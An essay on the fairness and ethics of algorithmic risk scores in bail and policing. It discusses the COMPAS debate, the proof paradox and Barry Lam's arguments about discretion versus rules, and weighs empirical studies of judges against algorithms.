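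In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company behind it replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were true. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rearrest rates across groups.

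The reason is visible in a short formula. If *p* is a group's base rate, *v* the share of flags that are right and *c* the share of dangerous people the tool catches, the share of harmless people it flags must be

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

Since *v* is 25 percent and *c* is 50 percent in both groups, only the base rate differs. It is 16 percent in group A and 4 percent in group B, which gives false positive rates of 29 percent and 6 percent.

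A county that wanted equal false positive rates could lower the threshold for group B until the tool flagged 29 percent of the harmless people there too, about 137 of them. But group B has only 20 dangerous people, so even if the tool caught them all, only about 13 percent of the people it flagged in that group would be dangerous. The county would be jailing more than a hundred extra harmless people to equalize the rates. Raising the threshold for group A instead would jail fewer harmless people, but a flag would then imply a different probability of danger in each group, and more dangerous people from group A would go free.

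Better records wouldn't remove this conflict, though they might shrink it if part of the difference in base rates came from policing. *Digitalizing Discrimination* (Huda 2025), a prize-winning student essay, proposes using scores to offer treatment and services instead of punishment, so that the extra false positives in a disadvantaged group would bring its members extra help. This works if the help is voluntary, but a compulsory program that jails people for missing an appointment would bring back much of the problem.

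### When a high probability is not enough

Even if the records were perfect and the two groups had the same base rate, the county would still be jailing people because of what others like them have done. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with criminal trials, where they call it the proof paradox.

The standard case comes from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard, and 24 of them attack and kill a guard while one stands aside. Nobody can tell from a distance which prisoner stood aside. The state puts one of the 25 on trial with no other evidence. The probability that he is guilty is 96 percent, which is probably higher than in many cases that end in conviction, yet almost everyone thinks the jury should acquit. Many people would be willing to convict if an eyewitness had identified him as an attacker, even if the eyewitness was less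 than 96 percent accurate.

Georgi Gardiner, Renee Bolinger and Seth Lazar, the philosophers in *Risky Business*, have all published work that bears on the problem, some of it after the episode. Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* (2019) holds that evidence proves a charge only if it rules out the relevant ways the charge could be false. In the prison yard, the most obvious possibility to rule out is that the defendant was the man who stood aside. The statistic doesn't rule this out, since the prosecutor could cite it just as well against the innocent man. An eyewitness may be wrong too, but the defense can ask about the light, the distance or an old grudge, and the answers bear on this particular defendant. A critic will ask which possibilities count as relevant, and why a 4 percent chance of innocence should count if a larger chance of an honest mistake by the witness may not.

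In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (online 2018), Bolinger argues that the evidence anyone needs before treating a claim as true depends on how harmful a mistake would be. She sees no special defect in statistics. Her example is someone who assumes a Salvadoran at a school is a janitor because most Salvadorans there are janitors. The inference may well be right, but generalizations about social groups make mistakes more harmful because many people rely on the same ones, so the same individuals are misjudged repeatedly. A later paper by Bolinger adds that individualized evidence usually goes back to something the person chose to do. People can protect themselves from such evidence by behaving differently, but they can't do much about belonging to a group.

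On this account, inputs to the same score may deserve different treatment, because a defendant can control whether he misses a court date but not his age.

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, would question the contrast that both accounts try to explain. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that all evidence is partly statistical. A jury believes an eyewitness because people who see something in good light are usually right about it. A judge who decides that a defendant "seems dangerous" is also applying a generalization, probably a worse one than the computer's. If so, a demand for individual treatment is often a preference for vague generalizations over precise ones. Schauer doesn't defend every profile. He thinks officials tend to give race too much weight, which can justify forbidding its use even where it has some predictive value.

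Schauer is right that courts can't do without generalizations, and this weakens the slogan that each person should be judged as an individual. But he doesn't fully answer the prison yard case. An eyewitness's reliability may be a statistic, but her testimony depends on what this defendant did. If he had stood aside, she would probably not have named him, whereas the figure of 24 in 25 would have been the same. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) call this property of the testimony sensitivity.

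### Does the argument carry over to predictions?

A crime that hasn't happened has left no witnesses or fingerprints, so no evidence of it can be sensitive in the way testimony is. A court that insisted on such evidence could never detain anyone as dangerous, with or without an algorithm. Stevenson and Mayson note that the view that no one should be detained on that basis has "wide currency among thoughtful people," but also that liberal democracies detain people preventively all the time, for instance in quarantine.

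A guilty verdict also means that the defendant committed the crime, while a detention order means only that he is too great a risk. A statistic can be good evidence of risk, even about a man who would never hurt anyone, so the prison yard example doesn't rule out scores as evidence about a defendant. That leaves the moral question of whether a risk he may be unable to change is a good enough reason to lock him up.

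Some of Gardiner's point still holds, because a bail hearing has its own relevant alternatives. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* makes the legal version of the argument. A tool can establish at most that a defendant resembles a higher-risk group, which leaves open whether detention is the only way to protect the public. A text message before each court date or a weekly meeting with a supervisor might be enough.

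Evidence about a defendant's present intentions comes closer to what a trial demands. If a man has bought a gun and told his former wife that he will use it, the threat comes from the same plan that would lead to the crime, and he probably would not have made it without such a plan. In the Salerno case, prosecutors had evidence about the defendant himself, an alleged Mafia boss, including wiretaps and witnesses who tied him to murder conspiracies. Courts now cite that ruling when they detain people against whom the main evidence may be a risk score.

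Bolinger's argument applies almost unchanged to predicted crimes because it doesn't depend on the crime having already happened. Each hearing uses the same age, address and arrest record, so a harmless person with a high-scoring combination will be a false positive every time.

The same consideration helps with suspicion. In *The Precrime Unit*, Lam asks Sarah Brayne why a high score isn't enough for individualized suspicion, and she replies that the question is as much philosophical as legal. A stop harms a person far less than a month in jail, so a much lower probability might justify it, and Schauer could add that an officer's hunch is a generalization too. But a person can dispel suspicion based on his conduct. If a man trying the doors of parked cars shows an officer the keys to one of them, the officer no longer has a reason to suspect him. If a score like LASER's were enough to justify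 a stop, it would justify another the next morning, because the score would be the same. That is a good reason to require some fact about what a person is doing, even if all evidence is partly statistical.

### Who may set the threshold?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to justify power. The right people must hold it and use it by proper procedures, and ordinary members of the community must be able to tell that they do. Officials therefore owe the public an explanation of their decisions and of the software behind them. The PSA does fairly well by this standard because its point system fits on one page, while a commercial tool with a secret formula does badly. But the public can see an open formula without knowing who chose the cutoff or why.

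California shows how easily officials can make that choice without the public. In 2018, the state passed SB 10, a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. According to Human Rights Watch, the law grew out of recommendations that a group of court officials had prepared in secret. A successor group invited Human Rights Watch to speak in 2020, but it closed the meeting, kept no record and wouldn't tell speakers who else was coming. Voters rejected SB 10 that November, a defeat that Proof Over Precedent's *Navigating Pretrial Risk Assessments and Cash Bail Reform* (2026) examines. The bail industry had campaigned against the law for its own reasons, so the result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of algorithms.

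Human Rights Watch (2019) urged an Illinois commission to avoid risk assessment tools and reduce detention directly. The state abolished cash bail in 2023, and its law lets judges consult a risk score but not detain anyone based on the score alone.

The tools remain common elsewhere. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from a group that analyzes human rights data, describes their use in many American jurisdictions, and Huda reports growing use in policing, sentencing and parole in both the United States and Britain. But Huda also cites a review of 36 validation studies of 11 prominent tools, including COMPAS, which found that most of the studies had a high risk of bias and left out the rates of false positives and false negatives. Without those rates, a court can't work out how many harmless people its threshold sends to jail for each dangerous one.

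## What does Lam think of algorithms that judge individuals?

In 2019 Lam gave algorithms credit for lacking a human weakness. He later became interested in discretion, an official's power to decide how or whether to apply a rule in a particular case. By 2025 he had written a book that warns against letting algorithms replace human decisions.

### Stories and predictions

In the Hi-Phi Nation episode *The Precrime Unit*, Lam describes two lectures he gave on crime forecasts like Flora Salim's. He told the first audience the real finding, that crime falls as a place gets more popular. They immediately explained that crowds make it harder to get away with a crime, so criminals go somewhere quieter. He told the second audience the opposite, and they explained it just as quickly, saying that more people mean more opportunities for crime. Lam calls this a "virtue and vice of human judgment." He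 says people easily find explanations and act on them, whether or not they are true, whereas machines "only make predictions."

Judges presumably share the weakness, though two lectures aren't a controlled experiment. A judge who hears that a defendant has just moved in with his mother could see stability or a life falling apart, and either story would sound convincing in court. A formula that gives the move no weight avoids this mistake, but it also misses cases where the move matters.

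Lam's own worry about the algorithms is who gets scored. He reports AI researchers' claim that their programs are far less biased than people, but he doesn't conclude that the algorithms are fair. He mentions a sociologist's proposal to put Fitbits on police officers to predict which of them would have unusually high stress responses and use force too easily. The same methods could therefore be used on the police, but Lam says that police forces, like the affluent, usually win fights over surveillance. Better data wouldn't change who wins those fights, which may be one of the problems described on the second episode's page as deeper than bias or bad data.

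### The 2020 season

The show's fourth season, "Crime and Punishment," came out in 2020, and the book grew out of it. In June 2025, Lam told Examining Ethics, a podcast of the Prindle Institute for Ethics, that most people inside the criminal justice system wanted to talk about discretion rather than the issues philosophers usually raise.

Hi-Phi Nation's *Police Discretion* (2020) begins with Supreme Court cases that gave officers wide powers to stop, search and arrest people in cars. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court held that officers who see a traffic violation may stop the driver even if their real aim is to look for drugs. Since almost every driver violates some traffic rule, officers can stop nearly anyone they choose.

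Lam then turns to the political philosopher John Rawls's test of public reason, under which the state may use its power over people only for reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept as free and equal citizens. According to the episode's notes, this test limits the police far more than the Supreme Court would, and Lam examines what it implies for targeted policing and racial profiling. A driver can accept being stopped for swerving, but he has less reason to accept being stopped because men of his age from his neighborhood carry drugs more often, especially if it happens every month. The same objection would apply to Operation LASER's bulletins.

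Judges and prosecutors presume that arrest is the right response to lawbreaking. In a bonus discussion, Lam and Sarah Lustbader, a writer for The Appeal, consider a presumption against arrest for acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them.

In 2020, discretion appears mainly as a power that needs limits, while in his 2025 book Lam argues for more of it. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to officials' reasons and officials remain free to choose. Lam proposes something like this in the book, writing that citizens are entitled to know the moral framework behind an official's discretionary decisions.

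### The case against legalism

*Fewer Rules, Better People* opens with a teenager in Dover Plains, New York, who stole bread, peanut butter and milk because his family was hungry. The police could have arrested him, but they arranged for him to work for the shop owner, who later let him come back and sweep up in exchange for food. Lam told Examining Ethics that the exchange was illegal too, under child labor law.

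Lam argues against legalism, the view that following explicit rules is the best default and discretion is at most a necessary evil. Kevin Corcoran, who summarized and criticized Lam's book in a series of posts for the economics site Econlib, says Lam presents the view fairly. One argument for legalism is that fairness requires the same consequences for people who do the same thing. Another comes from the ancient Chinese philosopher Han Fei, who thought that most people, including rulers, are mediocre at most things. A state that depends on wise officials will eventually run out of them, so it should depend on rules that average officials can follow.

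Lam replies that rules produce arbitrary results too. A voting age of 18 excludes some mature teenagers and admits some immature adults. A mandatory ten-year sentence for possessing cocaine applies equally to someone who let a boyfriend put drugs in her luggage and to a cartel courier. Rules also tend to get longer. When Lam gave his daughter the job of emptying the dishwasher, she found so many loopholes that the rule grew to a page, and he replaced it with a duty to do it "within a reasonable time."

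Lam also thinks that officials who only follow rules never learn to judge. A reviewer for The Economist complained that the book doesn't explain how fewer rules would make people better. Lam's answer, in the May 2025 Overthink podcast interview *Discretion with Barry Lam*, is that fewer rules are necessary for better people but not sufficient, because they give people room to practice but people also need training.

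### "The Coming of the Robot Rulers"

The chapter with this title applies the argument to AI, and Mathes reports that Lam's examples include algorithms that measure a person's risk of committing crimes. Lam focuses on deep learning, in which a program adjusts a huge number of internal values until its outputs match past decisions, such as verdicts. The resulting equation works like a very long rule that nobody can put into words. In a passage that Corcoran quotes for Econlib, Lam writes that the only coherent description of such an equation is that it fits the past verdicts best. He calls this "the endpoint of legalism," where "no one even understands the rules that govern us."

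Lam objects to unreadable rules because they leave people without reasons. The law against shoplifting has a purpose, so an officer can tell when an arrest wouldn't serve it, and a shoplifter can argue that his case is different. An official who applies a deep-learning score can't recognize exceptions this way, and the person scored has nothing specific to dispute. Lam compares AI to a bureaucrat who, when asked why a rule is right, only insists that it is the rule.

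Someone who favors the technology could answer that the county does have a reason, since it adopted the tool to prevent crime and can check whether crime fell. But that is a reason for using the tool in general, and it doesn't explain why a particular defendant got his score. Lam's argument depends on people being entitled to that explanation. That seems right when the outcome is jail, because a defendant who doesn't know what counted against him can't correct a mistake.

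Lam concedes that algorithms have some advantages over human judges. His example in the Overthink interview is the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, whose publisher has used machines to help grade essays since about 2004. Hunger may change a human grader's scores but not a machine's. A biased program is also easier to fix than a biased person, who may promise to do better and then not do it. But Lam complains that the grading software counts long words because they tend to go along with insight, and that it draws a precise line between a four and a five where no real difference exists. He considers some of these problems "irresolvable." The complaint about cutoffs applies to both older grading software and current language models, but the one about long words fits the older software better, because language models can respond to an essay's content.

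In Philosophy Talk's *Are Rules Meant to Be Broken?* (2025), Lam accepts automated line calls in tennis and thinks an automated strike zone in baseball might be good. He rejects automating calls on fouls, unsportsmanlike conduct and whether a pitcher hit a batter on purpose. When asked how to tell which decisions need discretion, he says it depends on the experts in each field.

He doesn't apply the distinction to courts in that interview, and it only partly fits them. Whether a defendant missed a court date last year is like a line call, and whether he meant to miss it is a question about intention. Whether he will commit a crime next month is neither kind of question, because there is no act yet for a machine to measure or a judge to interpret.

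### Is a risk score a rule or advice?

In much of his criticism, Lam assumes that the algorithm decides, but a judge may reject the recommendation that comes with a PSA score. This discretion resembles the first of the seven proposals that Corcoran lists in Econlib's *Fewer Rules, Better People* series, to build exceptions into every mandate from above. Kentucky's judges kept their discretion, since they drifted back toward their old habits within a few years.

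Judges can still come to treat an advisory score as a rule. A judge knows that if she releases a high-scoring defendant who then hurts someone, everyone will see the score, whereas she can point to the recommendation if she follows it. This fits one of what Lam calls the laws of bureaudynamics, that the pressure to remove discretion is always stronger than the pressure to grant it. So whether judges keep their discretion depends partly on what happens to those who depart from the score.

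The objection that the equations are unreadable doesn't apply to the PSA, because a defendant can see which facts raised his score. Lam's description of deep learning therefore doesn't fit this kind of bail tool well, though it would apply if a court adopted a more complex one.

His other objections do apply to it. A defendant who asks why being under 23 adds two points will learn only that younger defendants were arrested more often in the past. The cutoff is also as arbitrary as Lam says. The 21-year-old whose 5 points gave him a score of 4 would have got the same score if the police had arrested him the day before his 23rd birthday. If they had arrested him the day after it, he would have had 3 points and a score of 3, which in some counties could mean a different recommendation.

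A judge with discretion can disregard a difference of two days. But she must still release the man or hold him, so she has a cutoff too, and it may change from day to day. Lam would rather accept a shifting cutoff than a fixed one, because he thinks people can learn to judge better. Whether they do better than the tools is an empirical question.

### Do judges do better than the scores?

Publishers Weekly called Lam's argument in *Fewer Rules, Better People* "intriguing if mostly anecdotal." Economists have data on the question, and most of it makes judges look bad.

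Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges' decisions. The American Conservative reported that their simulations suggested the algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by a quarter without jailing more people, or jail over 40 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed court, according to Science Focus' *Can an algorithm deliver justice?* These large differences come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision, whereas judges in a real court decide what to do with the score.

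In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia responded to a risk score, which the state introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of larceny, fraud and drug offenses. Legislators had hoped to divert the 25 percent of prison-bound offenders with the lowest risk to alternatives such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing before and after the change, and between people with high and low scores.

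Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But overall incarceration didn't fall, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending did. Racial gaps in sentencing widened in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. Judges also used the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. The tool treated youth as a strong sign of risk, while judges tended to be lenient with young defendants because they considered them less to blame. This is the best evidence for Lam's view in any of these studies. The judges were weighing something that a forecast of reoffending leaves out, so a departure from the score wasn't necessarily an error. It also weakens the New York comparison, because a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have understood the risk and cared about something else too. This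 defense of the judges works better at sentencing, where blame matters, than at a bail hearing, which is supposed to be about flight and danger.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). In the city they studied, judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so differences in results came from the judges rather than their defendants. The researchers estimated how much misconduct each judge's decisions led to, and compared it with how much there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate.

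Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Han Fei would have expected the first result. Lam told Philosophy Talk that he is "more optimistic than Han Fei," and for bail judges the evidence so far is against him. But the second result fits another of his proposals well. He wants to give officials a discretionary budget, a limited number of exceptions that grows or shrinks depending on how wisely they use it. A new doctor, for instance, might get five or ten prescriptions a year for uses that regulators haven't approved. A court could likewise let each judge override the score a set number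 of times and give more overrides to the judges who do it well.

Those judges are hard to find because an override that jails a harmless person leaves no visible mistake. A budget based only on visible mistakes would therefore reward judges for jailing people. Angelova and colleagues could identify such judges statistically because they had many judges and cases, which a small county would not have.

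### Bias and the ethics boards

Radio hosts and podcasters have objected to Lam that discretion lets officials act on prejudice. He told Examining Ethics that he shares the concern, but that discretion isn't the problem, because its opposite is mandatory enforcement and no mandate would help. For example, if police arrest Black people disproportionately for some crime, he thinks nobody would want to order officers to make 30 percent fewer arrests of Black people.

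This is a good argument against that rule, but many rules lie between a quota and a free choice. For example, Human Rights Watch's proposed limits on detention would remove only the power to be harsh. Most of Lam's examples involve sparing someone, such as the hungry teenager or a jaywalker, so they give much less support to the power to be harsh. Mercy can also be unfair if officers show it mainly to people who remind them of their own children.

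Lam recommends training and data. With data, a police chief can see that officers in a department average two arrests a year for resisting arrest while one officer has 23. The chief can show that officer the figures, and may have to let them go if they won't improve. This is sensible, but it also uses a score to identify risky people, so the cautions from Lam's own episodes apply. For example, the officer with 23 arrests may work the worst shift in the city. The stakes are lower than in a bail hearing, though, and the officer can explain the number before anyone acts on it.

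Lam also wants ethics boards that review discretionary decisions and can remove officials for repeated serious errors. Corcoran asks in Econlib why these boards wouldn't themselves be subject to the laws of bureaudynamics. A board would have to treat similar complaints alike, so it would write down standards and add to them after each scandal. Corcoran fears the boards would become like institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects and which he considers extremely legalistic. He says he couldn't find an answer in the book.

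Lam's proposals partly answer the worry that a review board could become too rigid, since he wants mechanisms that periodically restore discretion after rules have reduced it. But someone has to write and run those mechanisms too. His remarks in interviews suggest a more modest defense, that he never expected to get rid of rules. He told Philosophy Talk that if he were in charge of every rule in the country, he would just add a clause to each allowing reasonable exceptions. On that view, a board that becomes too rigid would be a drawback of the system, but perhaps still better than no review.

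In Econlib's *Wrapping Up Fewer Rules, Better People*, Corcoran concludes that discretion belongs mainly at street level, where a bad decision does limited damage, and that people higher up should follow firmer rules. For bail, this would mean publishing a fixed threshold and letting the judge depart from it in a particular case. This usefully adds to Lam's view, because the choice of threshold affects every defendant in a county, while an override affects only one.

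### Are 2019 and 2025 consistent?

Lam appears to have reversed himself. In 2019 he praised algorithms for predicting without telling stories, and he said of PredPol that an accurate forecast doesn't need an explanation. In 2025 his main complaint was the lack of an explanation. He told Overthink that his views on AI change "the more techno optimists try to replace human judgment," so he may not regard them as fixed.

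The two positions are compatible if we separate forecasts from decisions. In 2019 Lam was talking mostly about forecasts for places. Parking a patrol car on a street corner because of a forecast doesn't single out a person who is owed an explanation, but sending someone to jail does. On this reading, Lam can welcome a machine's prediction as evidence and still object when it decides the case.

The story of the two lectures is still awkward for Lam. If people can explain any finding and its opposite, a judge can probably justify any decision and its opposite, and the reasons she gives may have little to do with why she decided as she did. Language models can now produce fluent reasons too, and it is just as doubtful that those are the real ones. Lam's best reply would be that a stated reason is useful even when it isn't the true cause, because a defendant can challenge it and a higher court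 can reject it. That defends giving reasons, but it doesn't show that human judgment is more reliable.

Lam's own evidence for discretion creates another tension. The Overthink hosts read out a passage from his book on the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's research into domestic violence. Arrest tended to prevent further violence when the man was white, employed and had no record, but tended to make things worse when he was unemployed or lived in a very poor area. Lam uses this against laws that require an arrest every time. But an officer who acted on it would be making person-based predictions himself, arresting one man and not another for the same assault because of how men like them had responded to arrest in the past. In the 2019 episodes, Lam asks what a fact about a group justifies doing to one of its members, and giving the decision to an officer instead of a formula doesn't answer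 that question.
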